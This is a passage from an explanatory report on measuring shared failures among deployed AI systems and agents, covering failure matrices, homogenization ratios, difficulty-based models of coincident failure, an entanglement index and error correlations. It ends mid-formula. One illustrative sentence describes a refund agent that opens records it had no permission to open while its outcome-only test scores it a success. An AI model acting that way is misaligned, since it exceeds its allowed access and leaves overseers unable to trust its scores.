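# Measuring Systemic Failure and Effective Diversity in Populations of Deployed AI Agents

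## Why individual error rates do not show whether AI systems fail together

Researchers mostly test AI systems one at a time and report an error rate, the share of test cases that the system gets wrong. But people often deal with several AI systems, so the harm depends on whether the systems fail on the same cases as well as on how often each one fails. Research on this overlap began with hiring algorithms and commercial image, text and speech recognition, and now also covers language models and AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages or approving requests.

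*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a small hiring example. Three companies consider the same ten great candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those two people have no job. If each company rejects a different two, six people lose one offer each but still have two others, so nobody is jobless. An auditor who examined any one company would find an error rate of 20% in both cases.

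### The failure matrix

The table below sets out both cases, with a 1 where a firm wrongly rejected a candidate and a 0 where it did not.

| Candidate | Same two: Firm A | Same two: Firm B | Same two: Firm C | Different two: Firm A | Different two: Firm B | Different two: Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
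| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each half of the table is a failure matrix, with one row per person or input and one column per system. The average of a column is that system's error rate. A row of all 1s means that every system failed that person, which is a systemic failure. The systemic failure rate, S, is the share of such rows, which is 20% in the left half and 0% in the right.

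Every column in both halves has two 1s, so no calculation from the error rates alone can distinguish the two cases. The error rates do put a ceiling on S. Anyone whom all the systems fail is also someone whom the most accurate system fails, so S can't exceed the error rate of the most accurate system. Below that ceiling everything depends on the overlap. If all three firms rejected candidate 1 and each chose a different second person, S would be 10%. (Whether 10% is a lot depends on how much overlap would arise by chance, and for that one needs a baseline.)

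To fill in the matrix, someone has to follow the same person or input through every system. A single company usually can't do this, because it doesn't see the other companies' decisions. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the study, says in *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that providers may not know they are all failing the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that privacy rules can also hinder linking one person's results across companies.

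### What counts as a system

In the hiring example, each column is a firm. The choice is less obvious with AI agents, because a column could be a single copy of a model, one of a developer's models, a developer's product, or a model with a particular set of instructions and tools.

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, all its copies have identical columns. A person who tries ten copies then does no better than with one, and S is the same for ten as for one. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, though, so a second run may succeed where the first failed. How much this helps depends on the source of the failure. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two sources of error in a learning algorithm. The first is training data that are unrepresentative for the person in question, in which case most new training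 runs on the same data repeat the error. For example, if the shared training data include no member of a small group of qualified people, every model may reject people in that group, even if its overall accuracy is high. The second source is the random choices made during training. In this case the data would support the right answer, so a new training run has a good chance of getting it right. The paper's theorems concern randomness in training, not the randomness with which a finished model picks its words, but the same distinction seems useful for reruns of an agent.

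Different models from one developer may have a lot in common, even though they are not copies. Whether a study detects this can depend on which other models it includes. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and estimated how far models agreed beyond what their ability and the difficulty of the questions would explain. The excess agreement fell to the level of noise when they included only OpenAI's models, but it appeared among those same models when they added others from different developers. This is because a question that every model in a narrow set gets wrong looks like a hard question, unless the analysis also includes a model that gets it right, which shows that the failure is specific to the set.

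S also depends on which systems are included. Adding a system can only lower S or leave it unchanged, so an S from three systems is not directly comparable to an S from thirty.

Even models from different developers may be trained on the same data or adapted from the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks). In hiring, many companies buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 figure of 700 companies relying on Hirevue, a supplier of automated screening. Those companies may still make different decisions, because a vendor may customise its product for each client and a client may add its own information.

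The remaining case is agents that share one model but have different instructions and tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) has some relevant evidence from programmers who used AI coding assistants in Kaggle contests, which are online data-science competitions. The choices programmers made themselves remained diverse, while the choices they left to the model converged on common defaults. If this carries over to agents, different instructions will make two agents differ only on the parts of a task that the instructions settle. The paper measured how similar the code was, not whether it failed, so it is a reason to test such agents as separate columns but not evidence of how their failures would overlap.

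### What counts as a failure

Toups and colleagues count only misclassifications as failures. They restricted their analysis to tasks in which each item has a single correct label, because the meaning of failure is clear in those tasks. Bommasani and colleagues also allow a second definition, under which any rejection is a failure, whether or not it was a mistake. This definition is useful in hiring and education, where there may be no correct answer to compare a decision with.

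The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose ten more people apply to the three firms without the required licence, and every firm rejects them all. If the firms reject the same two good candidates, S is now 10% (2 out of 20) when only errors count and 60% (12 out of 20) when every rejection counts. If the firms reject different good candidates, S is 0% under the first definition and 50% under the second. A high S under the second definition may not be a problem, since some people, like these ten, are rightly rejected everywhere.

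An agent that acts can fail in more ways than a classifier. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might quote the wrong amount, refund the wrong order, or refuse a customer who was entitled to the money. It might also pay the right amount after opening records it had no permission to open, and a test that checks only the payment would score this as a success. Suppose one agent refunds the wrong order and a second agent wrongly refuses the same customer. The customer got no money from either, so for the customer both entries are 1. The shop's accountant, who cares about money going to the wrong place, would enter a 1 for the first agent and a 0 for the second. Neither way of scoring is wrong, but they would give different values of S from the same logs.

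A measure of systemic failure can also include people whom most, but not all, decision-makers reject. Bommasani and colleagues study people rejected by all of them because they regard total exclusion as the gravest case, but they accept that rejection by most may be harmful enough in some settings.

### Two harms that need different statistics

The first harm is to people who can find no system that works for them. Toups and colleagues argue that going from no acceptances to one matters far more to such a person than going from one to two, but an average error rate treats the two steps alike. Someone whom one bank or doctor fails can go to another, unless all of them fail that person. S measures this harm directly, provided that people can reach all the systems in the matrix and notice when one has failed them. A patient given a confident but wrong diagnosis, for example, may not notice the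 error and so may never ask for a second opinion.

A serious objection to the hiring example is that it assumes a firm hires everyone its screening approves. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that firms usually have a fixed number of jobs, in which case the number of people without one is the same however many algorithms are in use. In their example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, so one candidate must end up without a job. A given candidate is left without a job in two of the six possible rankings if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if each firm has its own, so the chance is one in three either way.

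This seems right for jobs and anything else with a fixed number of places, but it has much less force where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. A voice assistant can understand one more speaker without failing to understand another. Likewise, diagnosing one patient correctly or completing one customer's task doesn't require failing someone else. Most tasks people give AI agents are probably of this kind, so S remains a sensible measure of harm for those tasks. In a hiring market, however, reading S as the number of additional unemployed people would be a mistake.

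The second harm arises when an organisation combines several systems to be more reliable, by taking a majority vote or keeping a backup. This approach relies on the systems making different mistakes. The three columns now represent three agents on a panel that decides by majority. In a third pattern of errors, A and B both reject candidate 1, B and C both reject candidate 2, and A and C both reject candidate 3.

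| Pattern of wrong rejections | Error rate of each agent | S | Error rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reject candidates 1 and 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each rejects a different two | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Each pair shares one rejection | 20% | 0% | 30% |

In the third pattern, every candidate has at least one agent in favour, so S is zero. But the majority vote is wrong about three people out of ten, which is worse than any member alone. The number of rows in which more than half the entries are 1 measures how often the vote fails. Copies of an agent don't change S, but they can change the vote, because two identical agents on a panel of three always outvote the third.

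Using a second agent as a backup for the first is closer to the first harm. The pair fails on the rows where both agents have a 1, which is the S of those two columns. But the backup takes over only if somebody notices that the first agent has failed, and wrong answers often look correct.

When many agents' estimates are averaged, the concern is the error that remains however many agents join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) calls this an aggregation floor and studies it with language-model agents in financial markets. When the market contained adversarial information, the agents' participation produced tracking errors five to seven times as large as noise alone would have. The paper attributes this to synchronised failures and argues that using models from more providers would not remove the main cause. The effective number of agents expresses a similar loss as the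 number of independent agents whose average error would be equally variable. Markets are a rather special setting, so the factor of five to seven may not apply to other uses.

### Algorithmic monoculture

A common explanation for shared failure is algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Bommasani and colleagues extend the definition to systems that share components such as training data, and this report uses their broader definition.

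Creel and several co-authors developed the best-known argument against monoculture, which concerns the first harm. As Hedden and Raghavan state it, rejection by one firm matters little if the next firm uses a different algorithm, but if all firms use the same one, the first rejection predicts all the others. Hedden and Raghavan are replying to this argument when they discuss fixed numbers of jobs.

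Kleinberg and Raghavan mainly study a loss of quality that affects the decision-makers themselves. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. If both use the vendor, the second firm has to hire the next candidate on the same list, which contains the same mistakes, whereas ranking the candidates itself would bring in new information. They prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, the vendor's ranking can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, even though the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgment. This can happen without any unexpected shock.

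The theorem shows that such a loss is possible, but not how large it would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms can pool more information than one algorithm of similar quality. They add that a single system combining all those algorithms could do at least as well, though they doubt whether anyone could build it in practice.

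Monoculture in how systems are made and chosen can occur without systemic failure in their outcomes, and the reverse is also true. Hiring managers with the same prejudices rejected the same people long before hiring algorithms existed, and Bommasani and colleagues note that uniform outcomes can arise without any monoculture. An auditor who finds a high S therefore still has to determine whether the cause was a common vendor, common training data, or inputs that almost any system would get wrong.

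## Counting shared failures and comparing them with chance

Three systems that each fail half the time will often fail on the same input by chance. If their failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure on an input makes another's neither more nor less likely, all three will fail on one input in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If each fails only 1% of the time, all three will fail on one input in a million. Chance alone would therefore produce an S of 12.5% among the inaccurate systems, while an S of 0.1% among the accurate ones would be a thousand times the chance level.

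For this reason, Toups and colleagues do not rely on S alone. S would mostly reflect how inaccurate the systems are, and researchers could not use it to compare populations with different error rates. Bommasani and colleagues add that shared failure deserves attention perhaps especially when systems are accurate, because a low overall error rate makes it easy to neglect the few people whom every system fails.

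### The homogenization ratio

To compare S with chance, Bommasani and colleagues divide it by the rate that independent failures would produce. If e₁ to eₖ are the error rates of the k systems, their homogenization ratio is

H = S / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ)

The product of the error rates is the independence baseline. Shuffling each column of a failure matrix separately preserves every system's error rate, but a row no longer belongs to one person, so the share of rows with a 1 in every column will be close to the product. The ratio of S to the baseline is 1 when the two match, above 1 when the systems fail the same people more often than chance would explain, and 0 when there are no systemic failures.

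Suppose three systems have error rates of 10%, 10% and 20%. The baseline is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%. If S, the share of inputs on which all three fail, is 4%, the ratio is 4 / 0.2 = 20. S can't exceed 10%, the lowest of the three error rates, so the ratio can't exceed 50.

Bommasani and colleagues also give a group-level version for cases where nobody can link one person's results across systems. It multiplies the systems' error rates on each group, averages these products over the groups, and divides by the same baseline as before. Suppose two systems each fail 30% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size. The products are 9% and 1%, which average 5%. Each system fails 20% of people overall, so the baseline is 20% × 20% = 4% and the ratio is 1.25. This ratio can show that the systems do worse on the same group, but not that they fail the same individuals within it.

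### The Poisson-binomial baseline

Toups and colleagues compare the whole distribution of failures with chance, not just S. They calculate the share of inputs on which exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k systems would fail if failures were independent. This is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials whose probabilities may differ. With the error rates above, the chance that no system fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 64.8%. The chance of exactly one failure is the sum of three cases, one for each system that could fail alone.

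| Number of systems that fail on the input | Independence baseline | A possible observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 71% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4% |

The right-hand column is an invented example with the same error rates of 10%, 10% and 20%. It has more inputs than the baseline on which all the systems fail or none do, and fewer on which only some fail. Toups and colleagues call this pattern homogeneous outcomes, and they found both surpluses in all eleven datasets on which they compared commercial systems. The surplus of inputs that every system gets right is not entirely separate evidence, though. With these error rates, an S of 4% means that at least 68% of inputs have no failures, because the more failures fall on the same inputs, the fewer are left to fall on others.

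The full distribution is more useful than the ratio to someone who combines systems by majority vote. A vote among these three would fail on 4.6% of inputs under independence (the sum of the last two rows of the table) and on 7% in the invented data. The vote's failure rate is thus about 1.5 times its baseline, even though S is 20 times its baseline.

### Why ratios from different populations are not comparable

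Dividing by the baseline accounts for the failures expected by chance, but it doesn't put the result on a common scale. This is clearest in a population of identical copies, where S equals the error rate e, so the ratio is e/eᵏ, or 1/eᵏ⁻¹, which varies with e and k.

| Error rate of each copy | Ratio for 2 copies | Ratio for 3 copies | Ratio for 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 625 |
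| 10% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Failures overlap completely in every cell of this table, yet the ratio ranges from 5 to a trillion. It grows as errors become rarer and as the population gets larger. Bommasani and colleagues designed the ratio to correlate as little as possible with accuracy, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of this.

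The problem also arises with real data. The error rates that Toups and colleagues published give a ratio of about 4 for a facial-emotion dataset and roughly 200 for a speech dataset. But the other two systems shared more than half of the most accurate system's failures on the faces, and only about an eighth on the speech. Ranking the datasets by this ratio alone would make shared failure look far worse in speech recognition, where S was 0.2%, than in emotion recognition, where it was 15.2%.

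It therefore seems best to report S together with the baseline and the ceiling. In the example with three systems, S is 4%, the baseline is 0.2% and the ceiling is 10%. Dividing S by the ceiling gives 40%, which means that when a system with a 10% error rate fails, both of the others also fail 40% of the time. A ratio is still useful for comparing populations with the same number of systems and similar error rates.

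### How varying difficulty makes independent systems fail together

The independence baseline gives each system (a column of the failure matrix) its own error rate, but it treats all inputs (the rows) as equally hard, and some are presumably harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out what follows when inputs differ in difficulty. The paper deals with critical software such as flight control, for which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would also fail independently.

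In their model, each team draws one program at random from a large population of programs that teams might have written. The result depends on the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. The derivation has four steps.

1. Two programs drawn independently both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². For any fixed input, then, their failures are independent.
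2. In use, inputs also arrive at random. The probability that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²].
3. The average error rate of a program is E[θ], so the independence baseline for two programs is E[θ]².
4. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance.

This gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Two programs fail together more often than the baseline unless every input that can occur has the same difficulty. The gap is exactly the variance of the difficulty, so the homogenization ratio for two such programs is 1 + Var(θ)/E[θ]². Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of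 25%.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains that if one of two programs fails on an input, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail as well. His example is an aircraft flown by computer, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in good weather. He notes that hardware engineers had a similar model, in which the failure of one emergency pump suggests that conditions are hard on pumps of that type.

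The effect can be much larger than with the coins. Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard and each system fails on a hard input with probability 0.5, while on the other 90% it fails with probability 0.01. Each system's error rate is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%. Two systems both fail on 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 2.51% of inputs, whereas the baseline is 0.35%, so the ratio is about 7. For three systems, S is 1.25%, the baseline is 0.02% and the ratio is about 61. The systems in this example have no common vendor or copied component, and they fail independently on any given input. But a failure by one system raises the chance that the input is hard from 10% to 85%, which raises the chance that a second system fails from 5.9% to 42.5%.

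A majority vote helps little here. A panel of three is wrong on 5% of inputs, compared with about 1% if failures were independent. The panel is hardly better than a single system, because on each hard input it is as likely to be wrong as right. Adding members doesn't help, since a vote among any odd number of systems that each fail with probability 0.5 also fails with probability 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee show that on inputs where more than half the population fails, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

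Even when redundancy works, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly understate how many are needed. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, for a spread of difficulties they thought plausible and an average error rate of 2 in 10,000, a voting system would need 17 programs to get its failure probability below one in a billion. If failures were independent, five would be enough. They had no data on actual difficulties at the time, so these figures illustrate how large the underestimate could be but don't measure its size in practice.

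The result is about averages over draws from the population. Two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs even if difficulty varies a great deal. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with getting two heads in two coin tosses, which doesn't prove that the coin is biased. So an S below the baseline for one pair of AI systems is compatible with their model, and a high S for one pair is a poor measure of how much difficulty varies.

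When difficulty varies, the ratio can also rise while systems improve. If developers in the example fixed every failure on the easy inputs and none on the hard ones, each system's error rate would fall from 5.9% to 5% and S for two systems would fall very slightly, to 2.5%, but the ratio would rise from about 7 to 10. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse this kind of trade-off in general and note that some ways of testing programs make each one more reliable but leave their remaining failures less diverse.

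### Systems that find different inputs difficult

Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from one population, so all programs tend to find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this restriction. They considered programs that teams develop by different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the same steps give

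P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy under the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than the baseline. Suppose again that each system fails with probability 0.5 on 10% of inputs, but that A's hard inputs are all different from B's. Both systems still have an error rate of 5.9%, but they fail together on only 0.11% of inputs, about a third of the baseline. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 1.3% of inputs, nearly four times the baseline.

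Littlewood and Miller show that beating independence in this way is possible in theory. Popov and Littlewood think the covariance will probably not be negative in practice, but add that the result for a single population is then the worst case. This seems a good reason to choose a backup agent from a different developer, but two developers can use different methods and still find the same inputs hard.

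### Whether to adjust for difficulty

Toups and colleagues considered adjusting the baseline for difficulty, which alone can produce a ratio of 7 or 61, but decided against it. They argue that difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. An input that is hard for one class of models may be easy for another, or for people, so a measure that corrected for difficulty would be relative to whichever group found the input hard. They looked at a random sample of face images on which all three commercial systems had failed, and had no trouble labelling the emotions themselves. This is some evidence that the inputs were hard only for the machines, but the check was informal and covered only a handful of images, and critics dispute whether anyone can read emotions from faces reliably.

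The definition of θ also supports their argument, because difficulty in the model is the share of the population that fails on an input, whatever the reason. If half of all developers trained their systems on data with the same mislabelled examples, the affected inputs would have a difficulty of about 0.5, as would inputs so blurred or ambiguous that half the systems failed on them. A researcher who subtracted the effect of difficulty would also subtract the effect of the shared data, which may be what an auditor is looking for. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that the difficulty of an input depends on how people develop the programs.

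The independence baseline is fine as a fixed reference point, but it nearly always underestimates how often unrelated systems would fail together. Toups and colleagues describe it as avoiding assumptions about how models are correlated. This is only partly right because, as Eckhardt and Lee observe, treating failures as independent implicitly assumes that all inputs are equally difficult, which is hardly ever plausible. A ratio above 1 is therefore not by itself evidence of a shared vendor, shared data or any other kind of monoculture. Toups and colleagues seem to recognise the baseline's limits, since in an appendix they try one that assumes some correlation between models and find that it describes the observed outcomes more accurately.

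Adjusting is also difficult in practice. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a real project, because that requires running many independently developed programs on the same input, and a safety project might have only two or three. This is much less of a problem with language models, since dozens of them can attempt the same test questions, although how independently they were developed is debatable.

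### The Behavioral Entanglement Index

In April 2026, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues introduced the Behavioral Entanglement Index in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. The index measures how much more often two models fail together than the difficulty of the questions would explain.

1. For a pair of models i and j, the difficulty d of a question is the share of all the other models that get it wrong. Leaving out i and j stops their own failures from making a question look hard.
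2. For each model they fit a logistic regression, a curve that gives the model's probability of failure at each level of difficulty. On a given question this yields the probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ.
3. If the two models fail independently once difficulty is known, they should both fail with probability pᵢ × pⱼ. The researchers subtract this from what happened, which is 1 if both failed and 0 otherwise.
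4. They multiply the difference by (1 − d)ʷ, which is close to 1 for easy questions and close to 0 for hard ones, and average over all questions. The main results use w = 1.

The weight makes a joint failure count for more on an easy question than on a hard one. Suppose only one of sixteen other models fails a question, and each model in the pair has a 5% probability of failing it. If both fail, the question adds 0.94 to the total before averaging. If twelve of the sixteen fail and each model in the pair has an 80% probability of failing, a joint failure adds only 0.09. The reasoning is that a joint failure on an easy question suggests a shared blind spot, while success on a hard question may show only that a model is capable. To test whether a pair's index could be due to chance, Kuai and colleagues simulate both models' results many times from the fitted probabilities and count how often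 the simulated index is at least as large as the real one. They then correct for having tested many pairs.

They applied the index to 18 models from six families, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology. The highest value, 0.053, was for two successive versions of Meta's Llama model, and the next, 0.040, was for a Llama model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the index were unweighted, a value of 0.05 would mean five more joint failures per hundred questions than expected. The ten highest values were all statistically significant. Six were for models from the same family and four were for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so choosing models from different developers didn't guarantee separate failures. The researchers note that their study can't establish what caused the overlap.

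The ranking may not show which models are most closely linked. Because the index is a difference, it tends to be higher for models that fail more often, which is the opposite of the homogenization ratio's bias. Two models that each fail on 2% of questions can't score above 0.02 even if they are identical, and all of the top ten pairs scored higher than that. Those pairs were all older Llama and Qwen models, which probably made more mistakes than the newest models in the study and so could score higher.

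The adjustment for difficulty is also incomplete, because sixteen other models give only a rough estimate of how hard a question is. Some questions with the same estimate are harder than others, and by Eckhardt and Lee's result this remaining variation makes models fail together. If true difficulty were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all 18 models failed independently at each level of difficulty, the expected index would be about 0.005 instead of 0. That is too small to explain the top ten pairs, which score between 0.021 and 0.053, but it might explain some weaker ones.

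A second experiment, in which three of the models marked the others' answers, suggests that the index is useful. Kuai and colleagues checked whether a judge wrongly approved more answers from models with which it had a high index. On separate questions in law and business, the rank correlation between the index and this bias was 0.51, compared with 0.06 for the plain correlation between the two models' failures. On a set of mathematics problems, the index's correlation with the bias was 0.44. These results depend heavily on the weight. Without weighting, the index's two correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.03, and on the mathematics problems only w = 1 gave a statistically significant result. There is no theoretical reason to choose w = 1, so further tests with the weight fixed in advance would be more convincing.

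The gain from using the index was also small. A three-judge panel's accuracy was 84.7% under majority vote, 88.1% when the judges were weighted by their accuracy alone, and 88.2% when judges with a high index were given less influence.

### Choosing a baseline

Measuring how many people are left without a working system requires only S, with no baseline. A person whom every voice assistant misunderstands is left without one whether the cause is a shared dataset or an unusual accent that any system would find hard.

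The independence baseline is for people who would otherwise multiply error rates together. Suppose a company has two agents, each with an error rate of 5.9%, and so expects both to fail on 0.35% of its cases. It should compare that figure with the rate of joint failures it observes. If the observed rate is 2.5%, the company has about seven times as many unhandled cases as it planned for, and it needs to know this whether or not case difficulty explains the excess.

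An investigator who suspects that particular systems share a flaw needs to adjust for difficulty, and the hard part is deciding whose failures to estimate it from. The index of Kuai and colleagues compares two models at a time, so difficulty can always be estimated from the others. When S is computed over a whole population, no other models remain. Difficulty estimated from the same systems may then hide any systemic failure, just as it hid the excess agreement among OpenAI's models when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone. An investigator who suspects a vendor should therefore measure difficulty with systems from other vendors. If the investigator suspects that all the vendors trained on the same flawed data, only people, or systems trained on different data, can show whether the inputs were really hard.

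## Error correlation and the effective number of agents

Because the homogenization ratio has no fixed upper limit, many researchers instead use a correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The correlations between pairs of systems also give an estimate of how many independent agents the whole population is equivalent to.

### The correlation φ

For two systems, A and B, every input falls into one of four groups: both fail on it, only A fails, only B fails, or neither fails. The table below gives an example with 1,000 inputs, where A has an error rate of 10% and B has one of 20%.

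| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A succeeds | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The error correlation is

φ = (n₁₁ × n₀₀ − n₁₀ × n₀₁) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

where n₁₁ is the number of inputs on which both fail, n₀₀ the number on which neither fails, n₁₀ the number on which only A fails and n₀₁ the number on which only B fails. Here φ is (60 × 760 − 40 × 140) / √(100 × 900 × 200 × 800) = 40,000 / 120,000 = 0.33. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of the failure matrix gives the same number. With p_A and p_B for the error rates, an equivalent formula is

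φ = (P(both fail) − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

The numerator is the gap between the observed rate of joint failures and the independence baseline, here 6% − 2%. The denominator rescales that gap. φ is 0 if the two systems fail independently and 1 if their columns are identical. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between correlation methods, points out that φ is undefined if either system never fails or always fails, because the formula then divides zero by zero. So a researcher who tests a very reliable agent on a few hundred inputs and sees no failures can't calculate φ for it.

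### How unequal error rates limit φ

Suppose A errs on 1% of inputs and B on 10%, and B fails on every input on which A fails. A's failures could not overlap with B's any more than this, yet φ is only (0.01 − 0.001) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30. In general, if p is the lower error rate and q the higher one, the largest possible value is

φ_max = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

When both rates are low, this is roughly the square root of p/q.

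| Error rates | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 1 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.69 |
| 1% and 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 0.09 |

φ also has a lower limit, which is close to zero when failures are rare. For two agents with error rates of 1% and 10%, the limit is −0.03, so even if they never failed together, their φ would be close to that of independent agents.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, conclude that φ measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly one depends on the other. In one of their examples, from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The death rate was 12 times as high without vaccination, but φ is 0.23, which many people would read as a weak relationship.

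They recommend measures that reach 1 whenever the rarer event never happens without the more common one. The simplest is Cole's coefficient, which divides the gap by the largest gap that the two error rates allow. For two systems that fail together more often than chance, this is

C = (S − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

so it combines the three numbers that the previous section suggested reporting together. In the example with 1,000 inputs it is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. For the systems with error rates of 1% and 10% it is 1. In the smallpox data it is 0.83.

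φ is still the right measure for some purposes. For example, the spread of an average depends on φ and not on Cole's coefficient, as shown below. But a low φ between a reliable agent and an unreliable one is not evidence that the unreliable agent succeeds where the reliable one fails.

### Tetrachoric correlation

Another measure without this cap is the tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900. It assumes that each input puts some unobserved amount of strain on a system, and that the system fails if the strain passes a threshold. It also assumes that the strains on the two systems follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). The method sets each threshold to match that system's error rate, then finds the correlation between the strains that would produce the observed rate of joint failures. No simple formula exists for this correlation, so a computer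 has to find it numerically.

For the systems with error rates of 1% and 10%, the tetrachoric correlation is 1, compared with a φ of 0.30. In the smallpox data, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.61. The two measures also differ when both systems have the same error rate, because φ falls as failures become rarer. The tetrachoric correlation is 0.5 in every row of the next table.

| Error rate of each system | Rate of joint failures | Ratio to the independence baseline | φ |
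|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.13% | 13 | 0.12 |

The most accurate systems in these pairs appear to have the most separate failures when compared by φ, but the least separate when compared by the homogenization ratio. Both measures are correct about the joint failures, but both also change with accuracy, so researchers need to check a trend in either one across model generations against the error rates.

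The weakness of the tetrachoric correlation is that it assumes the strains are normal, which cannot be tested from a two-by-two table. Two thresholds and one correlation can reproduce any such table in which all four counts are above zero. Pohle and colleagues approve of the measure but find its construction a bit artificial. The assumption seems least plausible when failures have abrupt causes, such as an outage of a search tool that all the agents use.

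### Whether two different wrong answers count as agreement

Both φ and the tetrachoric correlation use only the 1s and 0s of the failure matrix, so they treat two different wrong answers as a shared failure. This is appropriate when all that matters is whether the customer gets the right refund. But a shop might run two agents on every refund and pass the case to an employee whenever they disagree. If the agents give different wrong amounts, the employee will catch the error. It gets through only if they give the same wrong amount, so the shop needs a measure that distinguishes identical wrong answers from different ones.

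*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Excluding questions that either model got right prevents two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually correct. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on questions with four options, and 12.7% of the time on a second set of questions, most of which have ten options.

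This agreement rate doesn't measure how often both models fail. Two models that fail together on one question in a thousand could have an agreement rate of 100%. The comparison with random choice also has a similar problem to the independence baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one of three wrong options accounts for 60% of mistakes and the others for 20% each, two unrelated models will agree 44% of the time when both are wrong (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), instead of 33%.

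Error consistency takes a different approach and counts agreement on successes as well as on failures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed it to find out whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same images. They calculate the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong, c_obs, and the share expected if the systems were independent, c_exp. Error consistency is then

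κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

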